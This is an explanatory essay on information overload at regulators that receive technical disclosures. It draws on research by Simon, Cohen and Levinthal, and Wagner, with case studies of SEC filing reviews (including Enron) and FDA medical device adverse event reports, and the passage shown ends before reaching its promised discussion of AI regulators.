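# Information overload in regulators that receive technical disclosures, and what it means for AI regulators

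## How a regulator can receive information and not use it

Disclosure means information that a firm gives a regulator or the public because a law, code or commitment requires it. Governments rely on it because firms usually know more about their own products than officials do. In the United States, listed companies file accounts and statements of risk with the Securities and Exchange Commission, makers of drugs and medical devices report injuries to the Food and Drug Administration, and chemical companies notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) when they learn that a substance may be dangerous. More recently, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models have begun sending governments documents about the models' dangers.

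A duty to file a document ensures only that the agency receives it. Officials may never open it, may misunderstand it, or may understand it but lack the time or legal power to respond. Information overload occurs when a recipient gets more information than it can process, and so ignores, delays or misjudges some of it. Overload explains much unused disclosure, but an agency with plenty of time can still fail to use a document because nobody on its staff knows enough to understand it. Shortages of time and knowledge need different remedies but are hard to tell apart from outside the agency.

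### From arrival to action

An agency handles a disclosure in roughly six stages: it receives the disclosure, logs it, reads it, understands it, links it to other evidence and acts on it. Each stage can fail. Suppose a company that makes gas boilers must tell a safety agency about any valve that sticks during testing. It sends a report but leaves out the annex with the test data (receiving). A clerk files the report under the parent company's name, so a later search for the boiler finds nothing (logging). The report then waits for months in a backlog of unreviewed documents (reading). An engineer reads that a redesigned valve passed fifty tests, but doesn't notice that all fifty took place at room temperature, while the fault appears only when the valve is hot (understanding). Two other companies that buy the same valve have reported the same fault, but a different reviewer handled each report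 and assumed the fault was isolated (linking). Even if staff notice all of this and agree that the valve is dangerous, they may have no power to order a recall (acting).

One failure between receiving information and acting on it is enough to waste the whole effort. But acting includes deciding for good reasons to do nothing, so a low number of enforcement orders does not by itself mean that an agency ignores the disclosures it receives.

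An agency's records mostly cover the early stages of handling a report. The agency can count the reports it received last year and the reports its staff marked as reviewed, but it can't easily count the ones a reviewer misunderstood, because the reviewer would have to know about the mistake. Published figures therefore show backlogs fairly well but are a poor guide to what happens after staff read a report.

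### Too little time

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, observed in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971) that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". A new reporting duty therefore takes the time of a regulator's reviewers away from existing reports, even if firms pay for all the writing. Martin Shubik, an economist who responded to Simon's talk, concluded in the discussion of the paper that the best information system is not necessarily the one that processes the most data.

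A small shortfall in reading time builds up quickly. The numbers here are invented. An agency receives 1,000 reports a month and has ten reviewers who each get through 90, so it reviews 900. If *a* is the number arriving each month, *c* the number that staff can review and *B* the backlog, then after *t* months

B(t) = B(0) + (a − c) × t

If the agency starts with no backlog, it has a backlog of 100 × 36 = 3,600 reports after three years. If staff take reports in order of arrival, a new one then waits *B/c*, or four months, before anyone opens it, even though the agency has reviewed 90% of the reports it has received.

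If the agency hires one more reviewer, capacity rises to 990 reports a month and the backlog still grows by 10 a month. With two more, capacity reaches 1,080 and the agency needs 45 months to clear the backlog. It would be cheaper to have the original ten spend a tenth less time on each report. Each would then get through 100 a month, and the backlog would stop growing. The lost time may have been wasted effort, but the engineer may also have needed it to notice the temperature of the tests. In that case, the manager has replaced a failure to read reports, which the agency counts, with a failure to understand them, which nobody counts.

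Regulators usually respond to a backlog with triage, sorting incoming documents so that staff read the most important first or most closely. How well this works depends on how rare the important documents are. In another invented example, 100 of 10,000 reports (1%) describe a serious hazard and the rest don't matter. A reviewer who opens reports at random will open about 100 on average to find one that matters, but has about a 37% chance of finding none in the first 100. To be 95% sure of finding at least one, the reviewer has to open about 300.

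A regulator could add a filter, such as a junior member of staff, a checklist or software. The looser filter below flags 80% of the reports that matter and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't. The stricter one flags 60% of the reports that matter and 2% of those that don't.

| Invented example | Reports to open | Important ones found | Important ones missed | Opened per find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
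| No filter, staff read everything | 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Looser filter | 1,070 | 80 | 20 | about 13 |
| Stricter filter | 258 | 60 | 40 | about 4 |

The looser filter is very useful because it removes almost nine tenths of the reading and keeps four fifths of the reports that matter. But the 20 it misses are now among 8,930 reports that nobody plans to open. A supervisor who checked the filter by sampling those rejects would have to open about 450 of them to find each miss. Few agencies with a backlog will do that for long, so the filter's error rate tends to remain unknown.

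Padding slows the reviewer down even if it doesn't hide any important reports. If firms add another 10,000 worthless reports, the looser filter still catches the same 80 important ones, but it now flags 2,070 reports in total, so the reviewer has to open about 26 reports for each important one instead of 13.

Both calculations assume that each report is important or unimportant on its own, which is often wrong. Ten reports of the same minor fault may matter when no single one does, and a filter that checks reports one at a time will discard all ten.

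### Too little knowledge

Whoever sets up the filter has to know what it should look for, and a reviewer needs the same knowledge when reading. In *Absorptive Capacity*, a paper on innovation in private firms, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) gave the standard account of where this knowledge comes from. They defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends, and argued that it depends largely on what the firm already knows about related matters.

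They drew this explanation from research on memory. People store a new fact by linking it to concepts they already hold, so a person with few relevant concepts has little to link it to, and more exposure to the material doesn't fix that. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students whose first programming language was LISP, partly because the Pascal students better understood what the programming concepts meant.

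An organisation's capacity to use information depends on more than the capacities of its individual employees, because the person who receives a piece of information is often not the person who can use it. Many organisations rely on specialists, whom Cohen and Levinthal call gatekeepers, to follow outside developments and explain them to colleagues. This works only if the colleagues know enough to understand the explanation. An agency benefits less from hiring an excellent toxicologist if her colleagues can't understand her memos. Staff also need to know which of their colleagues understands what. People with the same training communicate easily with each other, but they tend to miss whatever falls outside that training, so an agency has to weigh both when hiring.

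In a fast-moving field, a firm that stops investing in its own knowledge may never catch up, which Cohen and Levinthal call lockout. Its managers don't know the field well enough to recognise signs that it has become important, so they see no reason to invest. If they eventually do, learning costs more than it would have earlier, because the firm has less knowledge to build on. Hiring outsiders or consultants helps only somewhat, because much of the knowledge that makes an expert useful concerns the organisation's own needs and routines. Cohen and Levinthal cite research that found considerable delays before new technical staff fitted in.

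Cohen and Levinthal's tests concern firms' spending on research and development, so extending their findings to government agencies is an inference. An agency uses what it learns for a different purpose, to make decisions that it may have to defend in court. It also gets its knowledge differently, which probably matters more. Firms gain much of their absorptive capacity as a by-product of doing their own research and running their own factories. A boiler regulator doesn't make boilers, so it has to acquire the knowledge deliberately, by spending on salaries, laboratories and site visits, and justify the expense to whoever sets its budget.

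Agencies also get weaker feedback than firms. A firm that overlooks a useful technology will often see a competitor profit from it, but an agency that misreads a filing may not find out until somebody gets hurt, if at all. Firms can also choose which outside knowledge to pursue, while agencies receive what the law requires others to disclose, written by people with a stake in how officials read it. These differences make lockout seem a bigger danger for agencies than for firms, at least where the technology moves quickly.

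### Why so much arrives

In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, Wagner (2010), a law professor at the University of Texas, traced the volume of material that American agencies receive to the rules they work under. Wagner looked at how the EPA makes regulations. The agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments from anyone, and then issues a final version. Firms choose to send these comments, so they are not disclosure in the strict sense. But like regulators that receive disclosures, the EPA's staff must process technical material that other people wrote.

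In rulemaking, anyone may submit any amount of material on any number of issues, and the agency has a legal duty to consider all of it. Wagner calls this "filter failure", a term she borrowed from the writer Clay Shirky. Courts, by contrast, have rules that make the sender do the sorting. Appeal courts cap the length of a brief and specify its margins and font size, and trial judges can exclude evidence that would waste the jury's time.

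Judges add to the pressure on both agencies and commenters to write more. They can send a rule back if the agency left a significant comment unanswered. Congress asked agencies for only a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose, yet Wagner found no case in which a court had rejected a rule because the agency's explanation was too long or too technical. An agency that fears a lawsuit therefore writes more. Commenters do too, because a company can normally challenge a rule in court only on points it raised, specifically and with documentation, during the comment period. A company that leaves a point out may permanently lose the chance to argue it, while including it takes only some of its lawyers' time, so everyone else has more to read.

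Groups that speak for the general public have little money to work through so much information, and some of them drop out. The agency then loses critics who could have identified weak arguments from industry, and it faces a one-sided record backed by the threat of a lawsuit. Wagner calls this information capture, meaning control over a regulator's decisions through excessive information and the cost of processing it. It can happen even to officials who are determined to resist, whereas older theories of capture depend on officials whom industry can win over with favours or the promise of a job.

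Wagner's main example is an EPA rule from the mid-1990s on toxic vapour from chemical storage tanks. Twenty-two companies and trade associations commented on the part about tanks, compared with two public interest groups and four states or associations of state regulators. The final package, which covered more than tanks, ran to 223 pages and dealt with over a hundred contested issues. To catch worn seals, the EPA could have required continuous monitors or regular checks with a gas detector. Instead, it required only that a company employee look at each seal once a year. Companies had 45 days to repair a leak and could grant themselves up to two 30-day extensions. Wagner suspects that the critics could not keep up and that the agency, working to a deadline, had to choose which issues to fight over. This is plausible, but the EPA gave no reason for its leniency, and Wagner acknowledges that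 it may have been a concession to win the industry's cooperation on other points.

Some flooding is deliberate. Wagner quotes a 1978 book on regulatory strategy by Bruce Owen and Ronald Braeutigam, who described how a firm that benefits from delay can "flood the agency with more information than it can absorb", and can bury a damaging document among irrelevant ones when the law forbids withholding it. But she thinks much of the overload happens without any such plan. A cautious lawyer who only wants to protect a client's right to sue submits about as much as one who wants to overwhelm the agency. A penalty for bad faith would reach only the second lawyer, and only if someone could prove intent, while a page limit or a compulsory summary would work on both. When disclosure is compulsory, unplanned flooding is probably more common than deliberate flooding, because firms may be penalized for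 leaving something out but usually not for sending too much.

One way the EPA copes with the volume of comments is to pay contractors to summarise them and draft the replies. Wagner cites a 1989 study by Rosemary O'Leary, who reported that the agency had come to seek fewer technical experts and more generalists who could supervise consultants. If Cohen and Levinthal are right, this gets the comments processed but reduces the knowledge that staff need to understand them.

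The most serious challenge to Wagner comes from Steven Croley, another legal scholar, whose 2008 book on regulation and the public interest she disputes at several points. Croley argued that an agency doesn't have to rely on any one sender. If one group supplies biased information, its opponents can rebut it, and officials who care about the public interest can take the source into account. He judged that there was little or no evidence of capture by information. Wagner answers that a right to comment does little for a group that lacks the resources to read the record. She reports that public interest groups comment on about half of EPA rules and industry on nearly all of them. This is good support for her point about participation, but it doesn't establish that the flood of information changed the EPA's decisions, and Wagner acknowledges that the importance of the agency's concessions to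 industry is still unknown. She also acknowledges that most courts defer to the EPA on technical questions, so the legal pressure in her account comes mainly from the agency's fear of drawing an unusually strict panel of judges.

Learner (2011), in *Comments on Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, accepted most of Wagner's diagnosis but thought it portrayed agencies as too helpless. Learner runs an environmental advocacy group, the kind of group that the diagnosis says is dropping out. He pointed out that trial judges routinely issue orders narrowing cases to their main issues, and that agencies could do much the same in their proceedings. He added that the internet has made company information far cheaper to get, and that environmental groups often find business allies who profit from strict rules, such as the makers of pollution control equipment.

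Wagner's account of the incentives seems solid, but her account of the consequences seems less so. Croley's objection is somewhat weaker for compulsory filings, though, because many of them are confidential and opponents can't rebut a document that only the regulator has seen.

### Inspecting routinely or waiting for complaints

An agency that can't read everything may decide to read little and wait for somebody to complain. Political scientists describe this choice with terms from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), which is about how the US Congress supervises government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, looking for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups spot and report problems, and then responds to the reports. McCubbins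 and Schwartz argued that fire alarms are more efficient, and that a Congress that seldom patrols has not necessarily given up on oversight. However, MacDonald and McGrath (2016) note that congressional committees also spend considerable resources on monitoring agencies, partly in response to alarms.

A regulator faces the same choice in overseeing firms. It can inspect them routinely, reading filings and visiting sites on a schedule, or it can wait for customers, employees, journalists or rival companies to complain. An unread filing looks less scandalous in a system that relies on complaints. It can sit in the archive until a complaint makes it relevant, and investigators may then use it to establish what the firm knew and when. For that purpose, the agency only has to receive the document and log it properly beforehand.

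Whether a regulator can rely on outsiders to raise the alarm depends on the harm. Someone outside the firm has to notice it, connect it to its cause and know whom to tell. The owner of a broken boiler will do all three, but a person who falls ill twenty years after exposure to a chemical probably won't. For a hazard that could kill many people at once, the first alarm may come too late to be useful. Overload can also keep outsiders from raising the alarm. The groups that Wagner describes as dropping out are often the ones that would have raised it, and publishing a disclosure gives the regulator little help if the disclosure is too long or too technical for outside readers. An agency that invites complaints also has to log and read them, including the large share that turn out to be unfounded.

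## Company filings at the US Securities and Exchange Commission

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviews company filings on a schedule, but it also relies on investors, journalists and auditors to warn it of problems. More than 7,400 companies send it regular reports, and its staff don't try to read them all. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress set a minimum for how often the SEC must review each company's filings. The SEC eventually publishes the letters it writes to companies about their filings, so researchers can measure how its reviews change when staff have too much to do.

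### How staff choose what to read

The SEC's Division of Corporation Finance reviews the filings. Its review programme had just under 300 staff in 2025, most of them accountants or lawyers, according to an audit by the SEC's Office of Inspector General, *Improved Documentation and Guidance Can Help Strengthen Corporation Finance's Disclosure Review Program* (2025). Nine offices each cover a group of industries, so staff who review a bank are usually familiar with other banks.

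Filings come in two kinds. Periodic reports, such as the annual report, describe past results and do not need SEC approval. Companies send transactional filings when they plan to sell shares, merge with another company or ask shareholders to vote. Staff screen transactional filings to decide which ones to review. In fiscal years 2023 and 2024, they screened 9,531 and reviewed 3,352 of them. They also finished 6,695 reviews of annual reports.

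Laura Anthony, a securities lawyer, writes on her Securities Law Blog that SEC staff review filings at three depths. In a full review, staff read the filing from cover to cover, checking both its legal compliance and its accounting. In a financial statement review, accountants read the accounts, the notes and management's commentary on the results. In a targeted review, staff look only at particular items, such as when the company counts a sale as revenue. Most annual reports that are reviewed get a financial statement review. Two of the nine offices did no full reviews of annual reports in 2023 and 2024. The Inspector General's auditors mention targeted reviews only for transactional filings.

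The SEC tells companies that its staff "selectively reviews filings". The law lists some factors that staff must consider when choosing filings, but the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance keeps its other criteria secret to protect the process.

When staff find a gap or a possible error, they usually send the company a comment letter, which may ask for an explanation, a correction, or a different disclosure in future filings. Before writing, they consider whether the missing information would matter to someone trying to understand the company and decide whether to invest. The company usually has ten days to reply and can defend what it wrote. Letters go back and forth until staff have no more comments. The SEC publishes the whole exchange no sooner than 20 business days after the review ends.

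### Enron and the three-year rule

Enron sent the SEC more than 300 filings between January 1994 and its bankruptcy in December 2001. According to *Financial Oversight of Enron*, a 2002 report by the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee, the agency reviewed the company's annual reports for 1991, 1995, 1996 and 1997, but not those for 1998, 1999 or 2000. It finished the last of these reviews in February 1999, almost three years before the bankruptcy.

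Even the three consecutive reviews from 1995 to 1997 happened only because Enron or its subsidiaries had deals pending, and staff read the annual reports while checking the deals. A pending deal also gave staff leverage they otherwise lacked. In September 1998 they sent Enron 15 comments on its 1997 report. Enron still hadn't replied in January 1999, when it applied to sell securities. Staff told the company they would delay the sale until it dealt with the comments, and Enron replied two days after applying.

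In those years, the division reviewed every initial public offering (a company's first sale of shares to the public) because it considered these especially risky for investors. It reviewed annual reports in whatever time remained. The number of offerings it examined rose from 805 in 1995 to 1,350 in 2000. In fiscal year 2001, staff completed a full or financial statement review of 2,280 of 14,600 annual reports, about 16%. About 53% of public companies had gone three years without such a review. Former officials told the Los Angeles Times (2002) that the neglect of Enron was normal. The newspaper reported that the agency relied mostly on accountants, investors and the press to alert it to serious problems.

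Outsiders did not alert the SEC to Enron's problems in time. The SEC received few substantive complaints about the company, and apparently none about the practices that ruined it. Enron's auditor had privately noted that the company's accounting was aggressive, but had also helped design some of the deals. All 15 analysts who covered Enron at major Wall Street firms were recommending its shares when news of the misconduct broke, and their employers wanted its banking business. In August 2001, press reports led the SEC to mark Enron's next annual report for review, but that report was not due until April 2002, four months after the company went bankrupt.

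It's less clear that a review would have exposed the fraud. A note in the 2000 report had seven paragraphs on Enron's deals with partnerships that its own finance chief ran, but his name appeared only in a different filing. Two sentences disclosed that Enron had sold unused fibre-optic capacity to a partnership for $100 million, $70 million of it as a promise to pay later, and had booked a gross margin of $67 million on the sale. The Senate investigators thought that a reviewer would probably have asked about such items and might have uncovered some of the wrongdoing.

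But they also reported that reviewers don't re-audit a company's figures. A reviewer can see that a company has explained its revenue policy badly, but usually can't tell whether it has lied about the revenue. Earlier reviews of Enron also give little reason to think that a review in 2001 would have caught the fraud. Staff spent three days on the 1996 report and had no comments. Their 15 comments on the 1997 report had little to do with the fraud, which had begun by then. A review in 2001 would have given the SEC a chance to catch it, but it's hard to claim more than that.

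Congress responded in 2002 with section 408 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law on company accounting. It requires the SEC to review companies' disclosures "on a regular and systematic basis", and to review each company at least once every three years. In deciding whom to review sooner, the SEC must consider:

- companies that have issued material restatements, meaning significant corrections to accounts they had already published
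- companies whose share price is much more volatile than others'
- the companies with the largest market value
- emerging companies with disparities in their ratio of share price to earnings
- companies whose operations significantly affect an important sector of the economy
- any other factor that the SEC considers relevant.

The three-year minimum would not have led the SEC to review Enron in time. The SEC already aimed to review every annual report once in three years. It counted from the end of the last review, which for Enron was February 1999, so the next was not due until 2002. The division now counts in government fiscal years, which end in September, and on that method the next review would have been due by September 2002, still too late. The factors for earlier review might have prompted one in time, since Enron was very large and important to the energy market. But staff told the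 Senate investigators that, under the criteria they used at the time, the 2000 report would not have qualified for review regardless of the schedule.

The rule helped with the wider neglect. In 2001, more than half of public companies had gone three years without a review of their annual report. The SEC Office of Inspector General found that the division met the three-year requirement in 2023 and 2024. Meeting it shows that staff opened each company's accounts, but is much weaker evidence of what they noticed.

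### The busy season

Most American companies end their financial year in December, so their annual reports reach the SEC at about the same time. Gunny and Hermis (2020), in *How Busyness Influences SEC Compliance Activities*, used this bunching to test how a heavy workload affects reviews. Their data cover 26,620 firm-years (one company in one year) between 2005 and 2013. About 71% had a December year-end, and in 7,386 the company received a comment letter on its annual report.

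Researchers can see the letters but not the reviews. If a company got no letter, staff may have read its report and found nothing wrong, or they may not have read it at all. A letter in 28% of cases could mean that staff reviewed 28% of the reports and objected to every one, or that they reviewed 56% and objected to half. In simplified form, the problem is to split one known number into two unknown ones:

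P(letter) = P(review) × P(letter if reviewed)

Gunny and Hermis estimated both decisions together with a bivariate probit, a statistical model that requires each decision to have some causes of its own. They assumed that a recent restatement, a volatile share price, a high price relative to earnings and the company's size class affect whether staff review a report. They assumed that other factors, including exact market value, age, losses, the choice of auditor and a December year-end, affect whether a review leads to a letter. If companies with volatile share prices get more letters, for example, the model attributes this to more reviews. It also allows for unobserved factors that affect both decisions.

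In the raw data, December companies got slightly more letters than others, about 28% against 26%. They also tend to be bigger, and bigger companies get more letters. After adjustment for size and other differences, a letter was an estimated 1.56% less likely in the busy season, which is a small effect.

The letters that staff did send to December companies were somewhat more likely to concern a serious problem. Of the 7,386 letters, 303 led a company to restate its accounts and 1,518 raised a problem with how a company recorded revenue. Gunny and Hermis estimate that when staff were busy, a letter was 1.92% more likely to lead to a restatement and 3.74% more likely to raise a revenue problem. They conclude that the SEC concentrates on the worst cases when time is short. That would be sensible triage, but the figures only measure the share of letters that concerned serious problems. That share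 would also rise if staff found no more serious problems than usual and stopped writing about minor ones.

Gunny and Hermis then looked for serious problems that staff had missed. In the 16,249 firm-years for which their model estimated a chance of review above 70%, they found 1,537 restatements that no comment letter had prompted. December companies were not significantly more likely to have one. This is somewhat reassuring, but a company restates its accounts only after somebody finds the error, so the test leaves out errors that nobody found.

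December companies also waited longer for their first letter than comparable companies did. On average, the first letter went out 152 days after the company filed. The model lets the extra wait vary with the company's characteristics, so its headline figure of 46.9 days isn't the average. For a company of average size among those that got letters, size alone reduces the extra wait by about 32 days. The average extra wait is therefore probably much shorter than 46.9 days, and the largest companies may not have waited any longer.

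The study's design cannot distinguish skipped reviews from lenient ones, and it measures busyness loosely, so it is risky to assume that its findings apply to other agencies.

On the first point, Gunny and Hermis let a December year-end affect the chance of a letter but not the chance of a review, so if staff skip more reports in the busy season, the model treats the skipped reports as reviewed without a letter. On the second, a company's year-end shows when its report arrived, but staff may not open it for months. A company whose year ends in September files around December. If its first letter takes five months, staff may well be reviewing its report in spring, when the December companies' reports have piled up. Some of the "quiet season" reviews therefore probably took place when staff were busy, which would make the effects of workload look smaller than they are.

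### Surges that nobody planned for

Transactional filings are harder to predict than annual reports because share offerings and mergers often come in waves. Ege, Glenn and Robinson (2019) found in *Unexpected SEC Resource Constraints and Comment Letter Quality* that SEC comment letters on periodic reports got worse when an abnormally large number of transactional filings arrived. They judged the letters by the work that went into them, their content and how companies responded.

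Investors also seemed to be worse off. In the quarter after staff closed one of these reviews, the gap between what well-informed investors and other investors knew about the company was wider. Share prices also reacted less to the company's earnings announcements, which may mean that investors trusted the figures less.

Predictability could explain why Gunny and Hermis, by contrast, found that staff coped fairly well. Managers know a year ahead when the December reports will arrive, and a former employee told Gunny and Hermis that the division hires temporary staff for the busy season. It can't easily do that for an unexpected wave of mergers.

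Urgency could explain it equally well. Staff have no external deadline for commenting on an annual report, so they can spread the December reports over the rest of the year. A company that wants to sell shares is waiting for an answer, so staff have to put other work aside. The surges that Ege and colleagues studied were both unexpected and urgent, while the December surge is neither. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a surge that was expected but urgent, such as a rush of share offerings before a known rule change, or one that was unexpected but could wait.

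In the years before Enron's collapse, annual reports went unread even though the boom in share offerings lasted for much of the late 1990s and managers had time to see it coming. This tentatively suggests that staff neglected the reports because offerings were more urgent, rather than because the surge surprised them. But this is only one episode, and managers who foresee a surge may still lack the money to hire for it.

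The two studies may also conflict less than they seem to. Gunny and Hermis counted letters, timed them and looked for restatements, whereas Ege and colleagues judged the quality of the letters. Staff could catch the worst errors in both kinds of surge and still write poorer letters. Deals tend to cluster when markets are strong, and companies' reporting and investors' reactions may change at those times for reasons unrelated to the SEC, which weakens comparisons between periods. Both studies measure what the SEC wrote about filings, so they provide little evidence about reports that staff never opened.

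### Weak records and fewer staff

Selective review depends on staff choosing the right filings, and the SEC has kept poor records of how they choose. A 2016 request from some members of Congress led to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Division of Corporation Finance's Disclosure Review and Comment Letter* (2017). According to Anthony's summary on her Securities Law Blog, the inspectors found that staff didn't always document their comments before sending a letter, left some case files incomplete when the letter went out, and recorded spoken comments inconsistently. The division agreed to fix these problems and was already building a new system to track reviews.

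Eight years later, the SEC Office of Inspector General found gaps in the records of earlier decisions about which companies to review and how deeply. Only one of the nine industry offices consistently recorded why it had chosen to review a company sooner than the law required. Staff had documented the scope of about 40% of the 43 annual report reviews the auditors examined, a small, non-random sample. The division's guidance on the six factors in section 408 had been in draft since May 2017 and covered only one of them, market value. For instance, it didn't define "significant volatility", so each office had to decide what counted.

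The division's leaders answered that the managers who choose companies for early review have long experience. They may be right, but the division loses that experience when those managers leave. In February 2025 more than a third of the programme's staff were eligible for retirement or early retirement, and 27 of its 299 employees then left or agreed to leave. Without a record of the reasons for each choice, the division also can't easily check whether the companies it picks have more problems than companies picked at random.

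A modest loss of staff could sharply reduce the number of these early reviews. Staff completed 6,695 annual report reviews in fiscal years 2023 and 2024, or about 3,350 a year. Reviewing 7,400 companies once every three years takes about 2,470 reviews a year, which leaves roughly 880 for companies that staff want to see more often. The SEC's budget request for fiscal year 2026 put the division's staffing at around 86% of its 2024 level. If reviews fell in proportion, staff would complete about 2,880 a year, leaving only about 410 for those companies. A 14% cut in staff would thus remove more than half of the reviews that the division chooses by risk, if it still met the three-year rule. Reviews may not fall exactly in line with staffing, but the auditors found that the programme generally completes more of them when it has more people.

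The auditors warned that the SEC's efforts to make it easier for companies to raise money could bring more new share offerings, which would add to the division's workload. They recommended that the division consider planning which tasks to prioritize if work increased or staffing fell, and managers agreed to do so by December 2025. In 2022, a contractor had suggested that the division use machine learning for parts of the work, but many of the contractor's recommendations were still under consideration in June 2025.

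The SEC is unlikely to get more money soon to deal with the problem. The White House proposed an SEC budget of $2.08 billion for fiscal year 2027, compared with actual spending of $2.2 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Plan Lowers SEC Exam Funding, Pitches CFTC Fee Offsets* (2026). Jenkins (2026), writing for the legal site TheCorporateCounsel.net, raised the possibility that limited resources would make it harder for the SEC to return to promptly publishing its finished exchanges of letters with companies. Until the SEC publishes them, company insiders know what it has questioned and investors don't, so he suggested that companies watch insiders' share trades more closely.

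## Medical device reports at the Food and Drug Administration

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives far more documents than the SEC, though most are much shorter. It receives more than two million reports a year about medical devices alone, according to *MDR Data Files*, its page of downloadable device data. These adverse event reports describe deaths, injuries and malfunctions that may have involved a device, anything from a thermometer to an implanted heart valve. A single report seldom proves that the device was at fault, so staff look for safety signals, which are patterns that suggest a hazard and justify an investigation. Government auditors have examined the reporting system repeatedly since the 1980s, and some of their criticisms have hardly changed.

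### The 1990 law

Manufacturers have had to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA since 1984. Hospitals at first had no such duty. In 1986 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals were reported to the FDA, and that more serious problems were less likely to be reported. Congress responded with the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990, which required hospitals, nursing homes and similar facilities to report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. They also had to report serious injuries to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if they didn't know who made the device.

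The number of reports then rose sharply, but few of the new ones came from hospitals. According to GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997), manufacturers sent about 75,200 reports in fiscal years 1987 to 1990 and 282,700 in 1991 to 1994. The Congressional Budget Office had expected hospitals and similar facilities to add about 40,000 a year, but they sent about 3,200. FDA officials attributed the rise in manufacturers' reports to better compliance with the rules and to silicone breast implants, which accounted for nearly a third of those reports from 1992 to 1994.

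Hospitals sent the FDA too few of the required reports and too many unnecessary ones. Between fiscal years 1992 and 1995, manufacturers told the FDA about 5,976 deaths and hospitals told it about 978. Part of the gap arose because manufacturers had to pass on every report from a health professional, even if they believed the device was not at fault. But the law didn't require at least 57% of the 12,688 reports that hospitals sent, and 5,865 left out what had happened to the patient. In a 1993 survey in three states, only 46% of hospitals and similar facilities knew about the reporting rules. Wagner's companies sent the EPA too much because their lawyers were cautious, whereas many hospitals didn't know what to send. The FDA was partly to blame because it issued its final rules in December 1995, four years after the legal deadline.

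### Fifty thousand reports in a queue

Most reports arrived on paper, and a contractor typed them into the FDA's database. When the volume rose, the FDA could not pay for the contractor to hire more people. It told the contractor to enter reports of deaths and serious injuries immediately and leave malfunction reports for later. Between March 1994 and April 1995, about 48,900 malfunction reports piled up. Many did not enter the database until 1996, and GAO put the delay at nearly two years.

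If the FDA reads reports of deaths first, it may be late to read the malfunction reports that can warn it before anyone gets hurt. A malfunction is a failure to work as intended, and manufacturers must report it if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. In an invented example, a fault silences a drug pump's alarm five times a month across the country, and one failure in 50 injures a patient. The first injury will then come after about ten months on average. By that time, an agency that collects malfunction reports will already have received about 49 warnings, while one that collects only injury reports will have received none. But if the agency leaves its malfunction reports unread for two years, it can expect about 120 failures and two or three injuries in that time.

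The FDA replied that staff had screened the waiting reports for urgent hazards and that it didn't believe the backlog had endangered the public. Screening could catch an obviously alarming report, but analysts couldn't search for patterns among the waiting reports because those reports weren't in the database.

Reviewing the reports was a bottleneck, as was data entry. In 1996 the FDA had 15 analysts for device reports, 14 of them nurses, and it expected more than 152,000 reports in fiscal year 1997. To cover them all, each analyst would have had to read about 10,000 a year, or 40 per working day. In practice, a computer picked out reports of known complications, and analysts saw only a sample of those.

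Reports did sometimes lead to action. In February 1985, a child plugged a wire from a baby's breathing monitor into a power cord and electrocuted the baby. By June the FDA had issued a safety alert and written to 31 manufacturers of similar monitors, all of which either changed their connectors or explained why their devices were safe. The FDA took much longer to act on hospital beds. Between January 1990 and June 1995 it received 102 reports of patients trapped in bed rails and other parts of the bed, 68 of them fatal, but it didn't issue an alert until August 1995. Most of the patients were elderly, and many were confused or had poor muscle control, so each death may have looked like the result of the patient's condition until somebody put the reports together.

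GAO couldn't establish how often reports led to action, because the FDA rarely wrote down what it did about them. Of 30 reports GAO examined, 29 gave neither the final cause of the problem nor any correction. An official explained that analysts had recorded a conclusion for every case in the early 1980s, but that this took too much work, and when reports multiplied the FDA chose to spend the time reading them instead. This was a reasonable way to save time, but analysts who later received similar reports had no past conclusions to consult.

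According to the FDA, 1,099 of the 4,365 device recalls it classified between 1985 and 1995, or 25%, were associated with adverse event reports. This is weak evidence that the reports prompted the recalls, because a manufacturer that discovers a fault may file the reports and plan the recall at about the same time.

### The 2009 audit

GAO recommended that the FDA track how long its reviews took and record their outcomes, and the FDA agreed. Twelve years later, the Inspector General of the FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services, found many of the same gaps. Device reports had more than doubled, from 72,886 in 2003 to 150,210 in 2007, according to HealthLeaders Media's *FDA Review of Adverse Events Caused By Medical Devices Is Inadequate* (2009). The Inspector General concluded that the FDA's device centre did not use the reports systematically to detect and address safety problems.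 Analysts documented little of their work, and the centre couldn't link its later investigations to specific reports.

The audit found that analysts first read fewer than a third of reports within 30 days, and fewer than half within 60. Shapiro (2010), in *The MDR Reporting System Badly Needs Reform*, says that this finding covered only malfunction reports that the FDA had assigned to an analyst, and that the FDA assigned just 10% of malfunction reports. HealthLeaders Media instead presents it as a finding about device reports in general. If Shapiro is right, analysts read only about 3% of all malfunction reports within a month. Nobody was due to read the 90% that were unassigned, though they may still have been useful because staff could search and count them in the database.

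The delays with urgent reports are harder to excuse. A manufacturer has five working days to report an event that calls for action to prevent a serious public health risk. Shapiro reports that analysts read fewer than 1% of these urgent reports within five days of receiving them between 2003 and 2006, and 6% in 2007. Manufacturers filed 54 of them in 2007, about one a week, so the time needed to read them can't explain the delay. Either staff failed to pick them out from the other 150,000 reports, or they read them promptly and didn't record it. The FDA's procedures required staff to have high-priority reports ready for review within 96 hours, but the Inspector General couldn't verify from the centre's documents whether they had.

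Other parts of the FDA seem to have made little use of the reports either. Only 5% of on-site inspection files from 2000 to 2003 referred to specific adverse event reports, according to Health Imaging's *OIG asserts FDA's CDRH is not efficient*. At least 526 hospitals and similar facilities should have sent the FDA a required annual summary for 2006, but the agency could produce only 220 summaries, according to the same article.

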